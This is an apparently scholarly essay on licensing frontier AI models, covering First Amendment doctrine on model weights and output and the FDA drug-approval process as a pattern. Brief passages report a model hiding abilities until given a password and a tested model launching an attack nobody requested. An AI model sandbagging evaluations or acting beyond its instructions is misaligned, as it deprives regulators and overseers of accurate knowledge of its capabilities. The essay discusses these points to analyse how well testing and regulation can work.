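Mark and Scher consider the parts of a model separately. They find that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in programming languages, discuss them and teach them in university courses. They add that a court might protect a company's commercial code less than the academic code in *Bernstein*. Protection for algorithms matters more for a rule that classifies or licenses research than for a licence to release a finished model.

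They think the weights are probably unprotected, partly because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper, which may make an artistic statement even though its lift shafts and fire exits do not. They acknowledge the objection that a language model differs from a building because its function is to produce expression, so nobody can neatly separate function from expression.

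Model weights cannot lose protection merely because people cannot read them. People cannot read the data on a DVD either, and a law requiring a licence to sell DVDs because of the films on them would be an ordinary censorship law. The better argument for Mark and Scher is that weights store a capacity to produce an enormous number of texts, almost none of which the developer has read, whereas a DVD stores a particular film that its makers finished and chose to publish.

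They see a text differently if a person uses the model to make it, because they treat the model as a tool that amplifies human speech. They note that the Supreme Court extended speech rights to corporations in *Citizens United* (2010) because corporations are associations of people. A model is not an association of people, so they doubt it could claim rights as an entity. A user has less control over a chatbot than over a paintbrush, but they doubt a court would deny her protection because the output surprised her.

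Mark and Scher's tool theory, that the person using the model expresses a message through it, fits drafting much better than it fits asking. The woman with the petition intends to convey a message to her senator, but somebody who asks how to culture a pathogen does not intend to convey anything. To protect the model's answers, Mark and Scher would have to rely on the listener, and they have already argued that an audience alone does not turn output into speech.

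Even if a court treated weights as partly expressive, it might not apply the strictest test. Mark and Scher point to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the publisher of a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit held that code can be both functional and expressive. It accepted that the program was partly speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did when run. A government that wanted to block the release of a model's weights would rely heavily on *Corley*, since the order there forbade publication.

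The comparison is closest for a model that can break into computers. For a model that explains how to make a weapon, the government would have to describe writing as a function, and a court that accepted that description could apply it to a printing press.

### From the answers to the release

If a court decides that a model's answers are protected speech, a licensing requirement would still forbid only the release of the model without a licence, not any of its answers. Most writers on both sides give this difference little attention.

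FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects the whole process of creating, distributing and receiving speech. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's warning in a campaign-finance case: "License printers, and it matters little whether authors are still free to write." It also cites appeals courts that refused to distinguish between making speech and the finished product, because the government could otherwise suppress speech by stopping people from making it. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for an obscene book without regard to whether he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that he would then stock only books he had read, and the public would lose access to the rest.

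The printing press is the most natural comparison for a model, since both are general-purpose machines whose makers do not choose the text. American judges have been wary of rules aimed at publishing equipment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink even though it did not depend on what newspapers printed. A model licence also singles out a machine for producing text, so a developer would have a good argument that releasing the model is protected because of what people do with it.

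A regulator may still ban a printing press that injures its operators, because the reason for the ban has nothing to do with the printed text. The Supreme Court similarly let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The closure stopped the sale of protected books, but the state acted because of the prostitution. By the same reasoning, refusing a licence because a model attacks computers without instructions would resemble banning the dangerous press.

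Barthold makes a similar distinction when he jokes that he will worry about a book as a product when its binding explodes. He accepts that states may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, but he says little about the dangers that licensing laws are mainly meant to prevent. In a footnote he dismisses harmful superhuman AI as too speculative, like a Bond villain secretly gaining control of every newspaper. Six months later, in British tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. That is far from harmful superhuman AI, but it is closer to a dangerous product defect than he allows.

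Comparing a model to a book helps the developer most if it publishes the weights, because every copy is then the same and a licensing requirement would resemble the English Act of 1662, which required a licence to publish a book. But nobody chose the sentences in the weights the way an author chooses the sentences in a book. A bookshop may be the better comparison. In Smith v. California, the Court protected a bookseller even though he had not read everything on his shelves, but it did not say that a bookseller who knows what he is selling is immune. A developer whose tests have shown that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent has that knowledge, though this would support punishing the developer after release more than requiring it to get permission first.

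The closest comparison to a hosted chatbot is a search engine, since both answer the public's questions on the company's own computers. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment protected a Chinese search engine that left pro-democracy writings out of its results, because choosing and ranking results is like editing. The activists who sued wanted the court to make Baidu include their work, so the case did not address whether a company needs official approval before launching a search engine. Still, a court seems very unlikely to treat such a requirement as an ordinary business licence if officials could refuse approval because of the results the search engine might return.

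The government's best recent precedent for closing down a service is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, which threatened a service where about 170 million Americans shared and watched videos. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress had a reason unrelated to content, the fear that China would collect data on American users. The government also worried that China would manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not rest its decision on that concern.

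The government could also argue that making speech deserves less protection than publishing it. FIRE acknowledges one ruling that points this way, *Price v. Garland* (2022), in which an appeals court upheld a permit requirement for commercial filming in national parks. That case, however, concerned government land, where officials have more power than they do over a private company's servers. The ruling also left the filmmaker free to show his film without a permit, whereas a release licensing rule would bar a developer from releasing a model without a licence.

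A judge reviewing a model licence could follow the TikTok decision and assume that releasing a model has some First Amendment protection, without deciding whether output is speech. She could then ask why the office refused the licence. If the evidence showed that the model breaks into computers by itself, she could apply intermediate scrutiny. If the evidence consisted of dangerous answers, the developer would argue that the office had refused the licence because of the content of the model's output, and the judge would have to choose between Salib's account of those answers and the listener's right to read them.

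## Drug approval as a pattern for approving AI models

A judge reviewing a refused licence would examine the evidence for the refusal, so a licensing law works only if the licensing office can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Supporters of licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that a possible executive order might let companies release some models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The remark appeared in a newsletter reposted by Encode, an AI policy group.

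### From laboratory to pharmacy

The FDA's power to withhold approval grew out of two disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Salvador (2024) tells the story as a warning about AI in *Certified Safe*, a proposal for licensing frontier models. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

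The sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve it for the American market. In response, Congress in 1962 required evidence that a drug worked, barred its sale until the FDA approved it, and gave the agency 180 days to review each application.

Today a company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The agency has 30 days to review the plan. At this early stage, the company still does not need explicit approval and may begin after that unless the FDA orders it to wait.

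Trials normally run in three phases. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and for common side effects. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. A single phase can last from a few months to four years, and the whole sequence can take a decade.

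The company must present "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect it claims, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA has traditionally expected two such studies, though a 1997 law lets it accept one with other confirming evidence. Each study measures an endpoint that the researchers choose in advance, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within two years. Statisticians calculate how likely such a result would be if the drug did nothing. The company must also show that the drug is safe. Because every drug carries some risk, the FDA weighs benefits against risks for a particular use, and it may accept side effects from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a headache pill.

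FDA reviewers usually have six to ten months to decide, and inspectors can visit the company during the review. If the FDA runs late, the company still has to wait. The approval covers the drug and its label, which lists uses, doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may market it only for those on the label, a limit that companies have challenged as a restriction on speech.

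After approval, the company must report harmful effects. The FDA can require further studies or a new label, and it can withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing. If the danger is imminent, the government can suspend sales at once. Salvador notes that companies recall nearly all dangerous drugs voluntarily, because continuing to sell them would be ruinous.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

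Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 law review article, but detailed plans for licensing the largest general-purpose models came later. Anderljung and colleagues compared a release licence to the rule that companies may sell only properly tested drugs. A developer would obtain and keep the licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards.

They thought a licence for training might be necessary too. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use a model internally for months or never release it. A training licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. They cited two American precedents for controlling research: the special certificate an experimental aircraft needs before test flights, and the rules that make laboratories holding dangerous germs register and accept inspections.

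Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 justified licensing. They would reserve it for activities where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. Under their plan, a risk assessment would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it under close monitoring for perhaps a year, released it with guardrails such as identity checks on users, or kept it off the market.

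AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more cautious, saying that the FDA offered lessons for AI but not a road map. In a passage that Remmelt (2024) quoted in a forum post of the same title, the institute credited the FDA with creating a whole field of expertise about medicines, whereas AI development remains opaque to outsiders. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' recorded discussion *An FDA for AI?* added that requiring approval gives the regulator valuable information before the risk has spread.

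Salvador designed a full procedure, though it borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would cover any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Salvador took this threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and believed that no model had yet passed it. A developer would need approval to move from each stage to the next:

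| Stage | What the developer must provide | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computation it will use | Exempts most projects below the threshold |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a timetable, predictions of its abilities at points during training, and evidence of safety measures and secure data centres | Checks the predictions and the security, then authorises training |
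| Training | Test results to compare with the predictions, and a plan of tests for release | Writes a list of requirements for release, and can pause training if the model far exceeds the predictions |
| Proof of compliance | Results and arguments showing that the model meets every requirement | Repeats a sample of the tests with full access to the model, then states where and how the company may release it |
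| After release | Incident reports, repeated tests and notice of changes | Inspects, and can fine the company or revoke its certificate |

The regulator and the developer would agree on the release requirements during the months of training, so the developer would lose less time than a drug company does between trial phases. Developers would also have a reason to predict a model's abilities accurately, because overestimating them would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating them could lead to a pause.

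Congress has not adopted any of these schemes. In July 2024 AI Now described approval before sale as a distant prospect, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that Salvador's threshold came from. The idea returned in May 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the White House soon seemed to retreat from Hassett's remark. Chief of staff Susie Wiles said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

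The same week, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind would let it test models before release. These agreements are voluntary, but some bills in Congress go further and copy parts of the drug approval process.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined drug approval as a pattern for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which Salvador answers. In a line Salvador quotes, they contrast AI with "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval works. The FDA can estimate a drug's risk of heart problems from decades of records, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models.

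By Salvador's account, they also warn that regulators may set standards around harms they have already seen, that companies might falsify the test data on which approval depends, and that the number of developers could become "so large as to defy manageability". They also see advantages, since a company that must satisfy a demanding regulator has reason to test more, and one that will soon need approval for its next product has reason to behave well now.

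Salvador thinks a regulator might manage without exact probabilities by requiring developers to make risks as low as is reasonably practicable. Salvador treats the number of developers as a minor problem because training a frontier model is expensive. But Salvador's proposal also cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold would cost $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million in 2024. If that happened, the regulator would have to license hundreds of developers or raise the threshold and let dangerous models through.

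### A drug has a stated use

A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular purpose, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. That purpose determines who joins the trial, what the researchers measure and which side effects are acceptable. Aircraft rules are just as specific. In Salvador's examples, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes, and a twin-engine plane must still climb at a gradient of 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet up.

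Unlike a drug submitted for approval, a general-purpose AI model has no single stated use. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the same writing skill can be used for a company memo or a propaganda campaign. This generality is the obstacle to approval, rather than the fact that the model is software. The FDA already oversees some medical AI as medical devices, according to the AI Now Institute's report chapter *The Food and Drug Administration*. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays, for example, has a stated use, and researchers can count the tumours it misses.

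Supporters of licensing can make the task more definite by asking the developer to show that its model lacks certain dangerous abilities. This gives testers something to measure, but it leaves out efficacy, which is half of the drug standard. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together and that AI policy has neglected efficacy. The FDA approves dangerous drugs when the benefit is large enough. An office that tested only for dangerous abilities would have no way to approve a model that can help design vaccines but might also help design a pathogen.

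Salvador's certificate partly makes up for the lack of a defined purpose by approving a model for a particular setting, such as internal use or a public chatbot, and outlawing any other release. This is close to a drug label. The certificate would do little to control models with published weights, which anyone can use in any setting.

A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug as directed. The worst harm from an AI model, however, may come from users who deliberately hurt people who never used it. Testers cannot enroll real attackers in a trial, so they have to imagine what an attacker would try.

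### A trial can measure what it might have missed

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true risk were *p*, the probability of seeing no cases would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is no higher than that. In general, if *n* patients have no cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. This works because the volunteers resemble later patients reasonably well. It also shows why the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval, since a side effect that strikes one person in 50,000 will probably not appear in the trial.

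If testers ask a model 3,000 dangerous questions and it refuses every time, the same arithmetic gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for the kinds of question the testers asked. An attacker can try thousands of wordings in an afternoon to find one that works.

Testers can also fail to bring out an ability the model already has. Anderljung and colleagues note that users greatly improved the performance of some models just by telling them to reason step by step, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Salvador adds that abilities could be hidden deliberately, since researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. Volkswagen did something comparable when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions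 and told them.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much better evidence than a test that finds none. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can, but if it fails, they may only have used the wrong prompt. The FDA can fairly make a company prove that its drug is safe and effective, because a well-run trial is a realistic way to do so. An AI developer under the same burden would have to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which no current test can do.

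If developers had to prove their models safe, officials could refuse any model they disliked, or approve every model whose paperwork was complete. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that approval would create "a false sense of security". The difficulty of proving safety is a practical reason to make the licensing office prove that a model is dangerous, as *Freedman* already requires of a censor.

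### Pills stay the same, and models do not

The tablets sold in a pharmacy should match those tested in the trial, so a drug manufacturer must get the FDA's approval before making an important change to the formula or production process. It only has to report minor changes. Requiring a new licence for every change to an AI model would delay repairs to its safeguards.

The proposals treat changes to an approved model much as the FDA treats changes to an approved drug, by matching the review to the change. Salvador would have the developer notify the regulator before retraining and repeat some of the tests while the service keeps running. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light risk assessment every three months and another before any large update.

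A model's abilities can also grow while its weights stay the same, because programmers give it better tools or users find better prompts. The FDA faces a mild version of this problem when a new medicine interacts badly with an old one.

A recall can work for medicines but not for published model weights. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons of sulfanilamide that remained. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on condition that they keep the weights private, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites.

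### A model can do harm before release

An unsold drug in a warehouse harms nobody, but a company can use an AI model internally as soon as training ends. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in the newsletter that Encode reposted that many of the most worrying risks come from this internal use. She argues that extra barriers to release would not address these risks and would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

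Her objection is strong against a licence that covers only release. But drug regulation starts earlier, because a company needs permission before it gives a compound to any volunteer. A licence to train a model, or a permit to use it internally, would serve the same purpose for AI.

Enforcing such a permit would be difficult. Salvador rates secret internal use among the most serious problems, because a company could copy a model after a supervised training run and give it to its engineers. A drug trial needs hospitals, doctors and patients, any of whom might report a violation, while a company can use its own model without outsiders noticing. Salvador's main remedy is to protect employees who speak up.

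Toner would rather give officials early access in an advisory role than a veto. She thinks the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, should have had early access to Mythos so it could help critical infrastructure operators prepare. Officials in that role would not have to decide whether a model was safe. But if they found a danger that no preparation could handle, they would need another legal power to stop the release.

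### The 2026 case against approval

Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, rejects the comparison with drugs altogether. He argues that a drug acts on the body, whereas a model is an information product closer to software or publishing. His description fits a chatbot better than an agent that can operate other people's computers.

He also warns about delay, because AI development cycles often last months and the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The FDA's six to ten months for a final review is a fairer comparison, and Salvador's scheme schedules much of the work during training. But a developer could lose its lead in even six months. Drug companies can tolerate the wait because patents keep competitors from copying their products for years, and Congress lets them recover some of the patent time they lose during review. AI developers have no comparable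 protection.

Castro's concern about politics is more persuasive. He points to Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War and asks how it would have gone if the government could have held up all the company's models. Presidents can pressure the FDA too, but a drug company can point to a trial that met its endpoint. An AI developer could not defend itself that way until the office published tests with definite passing scores.

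He adds that developers abroad will keep publishing open-weight models. The FDA can stop a shipment of foreign drugs at the border, but there is no comparable check on the models Americans download. A licence would still be useful while American models were well ahead, but less so as foreign ones caught up.

Castro would instead increase CAISI's funding and repair the insecure software that attackers already exploit. He concedes that voluntary testing does not settle how the government uses its access, and he suspects that officials might use federal contracts to impose conditions that no law requires.

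### What a licensing office could borrow

The FDA's record-keeping and inspection rules would transfer most easily to AI, because they do not depend on proving a model safe. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts, concludes that FDA-style documentation duties would be a large step forward for AI. These duties would also give the government something to enforce after a failure. Incident reports and the power to withdraw approval would work for hosted services, where the company can still act on what it learns.

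The 30-day rule for human drug trials would suit internal use or a limited release of an AI model. The company would notify the office and could go ahead unless the office objected within 30 days. The requirement of substantial evidence does not carry over to AI models, at least until researchers can measure what their tests miss.

Trial phases may be the most useful part of drug approval to copy. Anderljung and colleagues observe that developers have learned much about the limits of their models by releasing them to some users first. A licence could require a developer to offer a model to a small group, then as a public hosted service, and finally as published weights, with a review of incidents between stages. Outsiders would get access sooner than under a single approval at the end, which partly answers Toner's objection. Developers that publish weights because they cannot afford to run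 a hosted service would need financial help, or the rule would shut them out.

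## What happens when the FDA regulates words

Manufacturers rarely complain of censorship when the FDA refuses to approve a pill, because nobody thinks a pill is speech. But companies have gone to court over labels and advertisements, and a salesman over what he told doctors. Wiersum (2018) writes that in two decades the FDA lost "case after case" of this kind and avoided appealing its defeats. These disputes are a better comparison for a model licence than drug approval is, because in them the FDA was regulating words.

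### Why advertisements get less protection

Most of the disputes concern commercial speech, which at its core is speech proposing a sale. The Supreme Court first explicitly protected it in 1976, when it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices. But the Court gave it less protection than other speech, for two reasons. A seller can check facts about his own product more easily than a reporter can check the news. He also has to advertise to make money, so regulation is unlikely to deter him from speaking.

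Courts judge restrictions on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about an electric utility's advertising. The government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns illegal activity. To restrict any other commercial speech, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Wiersum argues that judges now apply this supposedly moderate test so severely that it amounts to strict scrutiny.

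### Waiting 540 days to print a claim

Under 1993 rules, a company needed FDA approval before it could claim on a supplement's label that the product reduced the risk of a disease. The agency approved a claim only if it found "significant scientific agreement" among experts that the evidence supported it. Congress had allowed a lower standard for supplements than for food, as Gilhooley notes in *The Impact and Limits of the Constitutional Deregulation of Health Claims*, but the FDA applied the food standard to both. A company that printed an unapproved claim risked criminal prosecution.

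A trade association and a shop challenged the rules without submitting a health claim for approval. The trial judge objected mainly that the FDA had no deadline for a final decision, so the agency wrote one, and Congress then set a 540-day limit. The government also argued that the prior-restraint doctrine does not apply to commercial speech.

In *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998), the Second Circuit rejected that argument but upheld the rules. It treated the 540-day wait as a prior restraint and asked whether it was longer than necessary under *Central Hudson*. It found the wait reasonable because the speech was purely commercial, the subject was health, and the agency needed time to study the evidence. It also found the FDA's standard definite enough to limit officials' discretion. The judges added that the scheme would have been unconstitutional without a deadline.

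After the government won, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In the government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Waxman, Hunger and colleagues pointed out that the Court had already suggested that a state could preview a utility's advertising campaigns. The Court declined to take the case.

This is probably the most helpful FDA precedent for a licensing office, because an appeals court called an approval requirement a prior restraint and still allowed it. But the court approved only the waiting period. It declined to decide whether the FDA could permanently ban a truthful claim, because the challengers had not proposed one and the judges could not tell whether a hypothetical claim was misleading. It also did not consider what would happen if the agency missed its deadline. The statute required the agency only to explain a missed deadline to Congress.

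People could still spread the same information through books, magazines and advertising away from the label, which the FDA did not control, and the rules did not stop shops from selling the supplement. Refusing to license a model would keep both the product and anything it might output from the public.

### Disclaimers before bans

Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who marketed supplements, proposed four health claims. One was that antioxidant vitamins "may reduce the risk of certain kinds of cancers". Another was that 0.8 milligrams of folic acid in a supplement prevented certain birth defects better than a smaller amount in food. The FDA rejected all four. It also refused to allow weaker claims with a disclaimer, because it doubted that shoppers could tell which claims were preliminary.

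In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA. The government had argued that health claims for supplements were inherently misleading if they lacked significant scientific agreement. The court said this treated shoppers as if they were buying "while hypnotized" and called the argument "almost frivolous". The judges accepted that the claims might mislead some people, but held that the FDA had to consider whether a disclaimer would correct the problem before it banned them. They also required the agency to explain what "significant scientific agreement" meant, but left the requirement of advance approval in place.

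The court left the FDA some power to ban claims. If the evidence against a claim outweighed the evidence for it, a disclaimer might not be enough. The judges also stressed that the government had not called these supplements dangerous, and suggested in a footnote that drugs were different because they could do much more harm.

The FDA was slow to comply. Two years later, a trial judge ordered it to draft "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimers and suggested that it finish within 60 days, according to the FDA's letter to Pearson's lawyer. The FDA later considered formal procedures for "qualified health claims", which carry such a disclaimer. An AI developer that won a similar case could also wait years to benefit.

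Under *Pearson*'s reasoning, a licensing office would have to try requiring disclaimers about the strength of the evidence before refusing a licence to a model that gives unreliable medical or legal advice. Disclaimers would not help with a model that correctly explains how to grow a pathogen, because the danger comes from the user understanding the answer.

### Words that turn a product into a drug

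The law defines a drug partly by its purpose, so the seller's words can decide which rules apply. A plant extract sold as a supplement may become an unapproved drug if the label claims that it cures a disease. The D.C. Circuit (2004) observed in *Whitaker v. Thompson* that the FDA's regulation of such products "commonly turns on the nature of the claims". The court let the agency treat one such claim, that saw palmetto relieved the symptoms of an enlarged prostate, as evidence that the seller intended the product as a drug.

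After losing *Pearson*, the government argued that because it could put every supplement with a health claim through full drug approval, it must also have the lesser power to choose which claims to exempt. When the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that the government had raised this argument too late and that he was "dubious" of it anyway. Defenders of model licensing may make a similar argument, that a government entitled to keep a dangerous model off the market may also allow it only if its answers are acceptable. Silberman's doubt suggests that judges would examine the condition on speech separately.

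The Supreme Court considered a limit on drug advertising in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). Pharmacists sometimes mix a medicine for one patient, such as a child who cannot swallow pills. They cannot afford clinical trials for each mixture, so Congress exempted these compounded drugs from FDA approval, on conditions that included not advertising any particular compounded drug. The government treated advertising as a sign that a pharmacy was operating as a drug manufacturer.

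The Court struck down the advertising ban five to four under *Central Hudson*. It agreed that the government had an important interest in protecting the drug approval process, but Justice O'Connor listed ways to do so without restricting speech, such as limiting how much of a drug a pharmacy could make or forbidding wholesale sales. The government had not explained why these would fail. "Regulating speech must be a last—not first—resort," she wrote. She also rejected the argument that the government may withhold truthful information because people might make bad decisions with it. Justice Stephen Breyer and the other dissenters feared that advertisements would lead patients to obtain untested drugs they did not clearly need.

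A licensing law could easily make the same mistake. Congress could exempt small research models by setting a limit on computation or on the number of users, but an exemption that a laboratory lost by promoting its model or letting it discuss medicine would be hard to defend under *Western States*. O'Connor's remark about bad decisions helps developers less than it seems to, because she was discussing patients who might harm themselves, not others.

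### A salesman's conversations

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug. Its active ingredient is GHB, also known as a date-rape drug, as Whittemore notes in the case brief *United States v. Caronia*. Caronia promoted Xyrem to doctors for off-label uses, which the FDA had not approved, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. The trial judge sentenced him to a $25 fine, a year of probation and 100 hours of community service.

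In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned a drug salesman's conviction by two votes to one. The government claimed that it had used his words only as evidence that the company intended the drug for unapproved uses. The majority called this "simply not true", according to Skadden's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction Based on Off-Label Promotion* (2012), because prosecutors had treated the promotion itself as the crime. The court found that the government's reading of the law restricted speech based on both its content and the speaker, since a doctor could freely say what a salesman could not. Because that reading failed even the *Central Hudson* test, the majority interpreted the statute as allowing truthful promotion of a lawful use. Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, arguing that the decision threatened the whole system of drug approval.

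Her fear has some basis. If a manufacturer could win approval for one small use and then promote the drug for everything else, it would have little reason to test the other uses. But lawyers writing the next day in *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction On First Amendment Grounds* (2012) noted that the court had left open whether prosecutors could still use promotion as evidence of a drug's intended use. The ruling also covered only truthful speech about off-label prescribing, which is lawful.

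For AI, *Caronia* mainly concerns what a company may tell customers about a model after approval. A licence limited to particular settings could still forbid the company to offer the model in others, because that restricts the service it provides. It would be much harder to punish the company for accurately telling customers that the model also performs well at a lawful task the licensing office never reviewed.

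### The E-meter

In 1963 federal officers seized more than a hundred E-meters and a large quantity of literature from the Founding Church of Scientology in Washington. Scientologists use the E-meter, which measures small changes in the skin's electrical resistance, during a form of counselling called auditing. The FDA accused the Church of misbranding the device, arguing that the literature was its labelling and made false claims about curing illness, and a jury agreed.

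In *Founding Church of Scientology v. United States* (1969), the D.C. Circuit reversed the verdict. The Church had presented evidence that it was a religion, and the government had not contested it. Judge J. Skelly Wright relied on a Supreme Court rule that juries may not decide whether religious beliefs are true. He held that the FDA could not treat writings about religious doctrine as labelling in order to prove them false. The jury might have relied on those writings, so the verdict could not stand. The government could still act against claims that were not religious.

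On retrial in 1971, Judge Gerhard Gesell found that some of the literature made ordinary medical claims that were false. He allowed the Church to use the devices in genuine religious counselling rather than letting the government destroy them, but required them to carry a warning that they had no value in diagnosing or treating disease.

The case gives AI developers limited help because its protection came from religious freedom, which few of them could claim. Gesell's remedy is more instructive. The product had both a protected use and a harmful one, so he kept it available but limited how people could use it and required a warning. He could do this partly because the machine was separate from the books, which let him judge the medical claims without judging everything else the Church had written. A language model is both the device and the literature. A licensing office could still separate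 its uses, for example by allowing a chat service while refusing permission to market the model as a diagnostic tool.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are commercial speech

The *Central Hudson* test would help a licensing office, which might cite the 540-day review period in *Nutritional Health Alliance* to defend an advance-approval rule, but a chatbot's answer seldom proposes a sale. Charging a subscription fee does not change this, because people also pay for newspapers and novels, which get full protection. If a court treats a chatbot's explanation of the French Revolution as speech at all, the court would have no reason to classify it as commercial speech, like a vitamin label.

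The reasons for giving advertisements less protection also apply poorly to AI models. A vitamin company can check the few claims on its label, but no developer can check millions of answers on every subject. A vitamin company must also advertise to survive, while an AI company can drop almost any single topic and lose little business. If a licence depended on how a model discussed vaccines, the developer's easiest response would be to make the model refuse to discuss them. This makes a model's output unusually easy to suppress, whereas the Court assumed that advertising is hard to deter.

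Some speech by or about AI models is still advertising, such as a shop's chatbot recommending the shop's own shoes, or a paid recommendation inside an ordinary answer. The clearest example is a developer's statements about its own model. If a company tells customers that its model never gives instructions for making weapons, a regulator could require evidence for the claim and punish the company if it is misleading. Congress could perhaps even require approval before a company advertises a model as safe, with a definite standard and a deadline for the decision. But this would regulate claims about the model, as the FDA regulates claims about vitamins, and the company could still release the model without the claim.

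### Software that informs and software that decides

The FDA's dealings with medical software come closest to model licensing, because there the words come out of the product. The law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software, which helps doctors and other professionals choose tests and treatments. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

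- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition separates software that informs a clinician from software that in practice decides for her. A program that suggests an antibiotic can qualify if it shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion. A program that sets the dose on an infusion pump cannot, because nobody reviews the dose before the patient gets it.

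The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency expects the software to explain its logic and the data behind it in plain language. It considers independent review unrealistic in an emergency, when doctors have no time for it. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance is not binding law, so a later administration could tighten it again.

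The exemption draws a line close to the one in *Vartuli*, although Congress did not write it to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Vartuli*, the court denied protection to trading signals that customers were supposed to obey without thinking. Under both, the government has more power when nobody exercises judgment between the software's output and its effect. The exemption has the advantage of depending on how the software is built, whereas *Vartuli* depended largely on what the seller told customers to do in its advertisements.

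A language model fits the fourth condition poorly. It can cite a guideline that the doctor can check, but neither she nor the developer can fully see why it recommended one treatment over another, and its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. The exemption also covers only software for professionals, so a program that gives patients the same recommendation does not qualify. Yet a general chatbot that answers patients' questions every day may fall outside device rules altogether, because its developer does not sell it for medical use.

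A frontier licence modelled on the FDA's authority would fail, because that authority depends on what the maker intends, and no developer intends its model to help build a weapon. A licensing law would have to depend on what the model can do, regardless of its maker's purpose, which is a much broader power than the FDA has over software.

### How far the comparison holds

The FDA comparison holds best for a model that is sold for one stated job and acts without human review, such as a program that sets insulin doses. The regulator can measure the program's errors at that job, and a company would struggle to argue that a dose sent to a pump is expression. The same reasoning extends to agents that move money or operate machinery, although a general-purpose agent has no single job to test it on.

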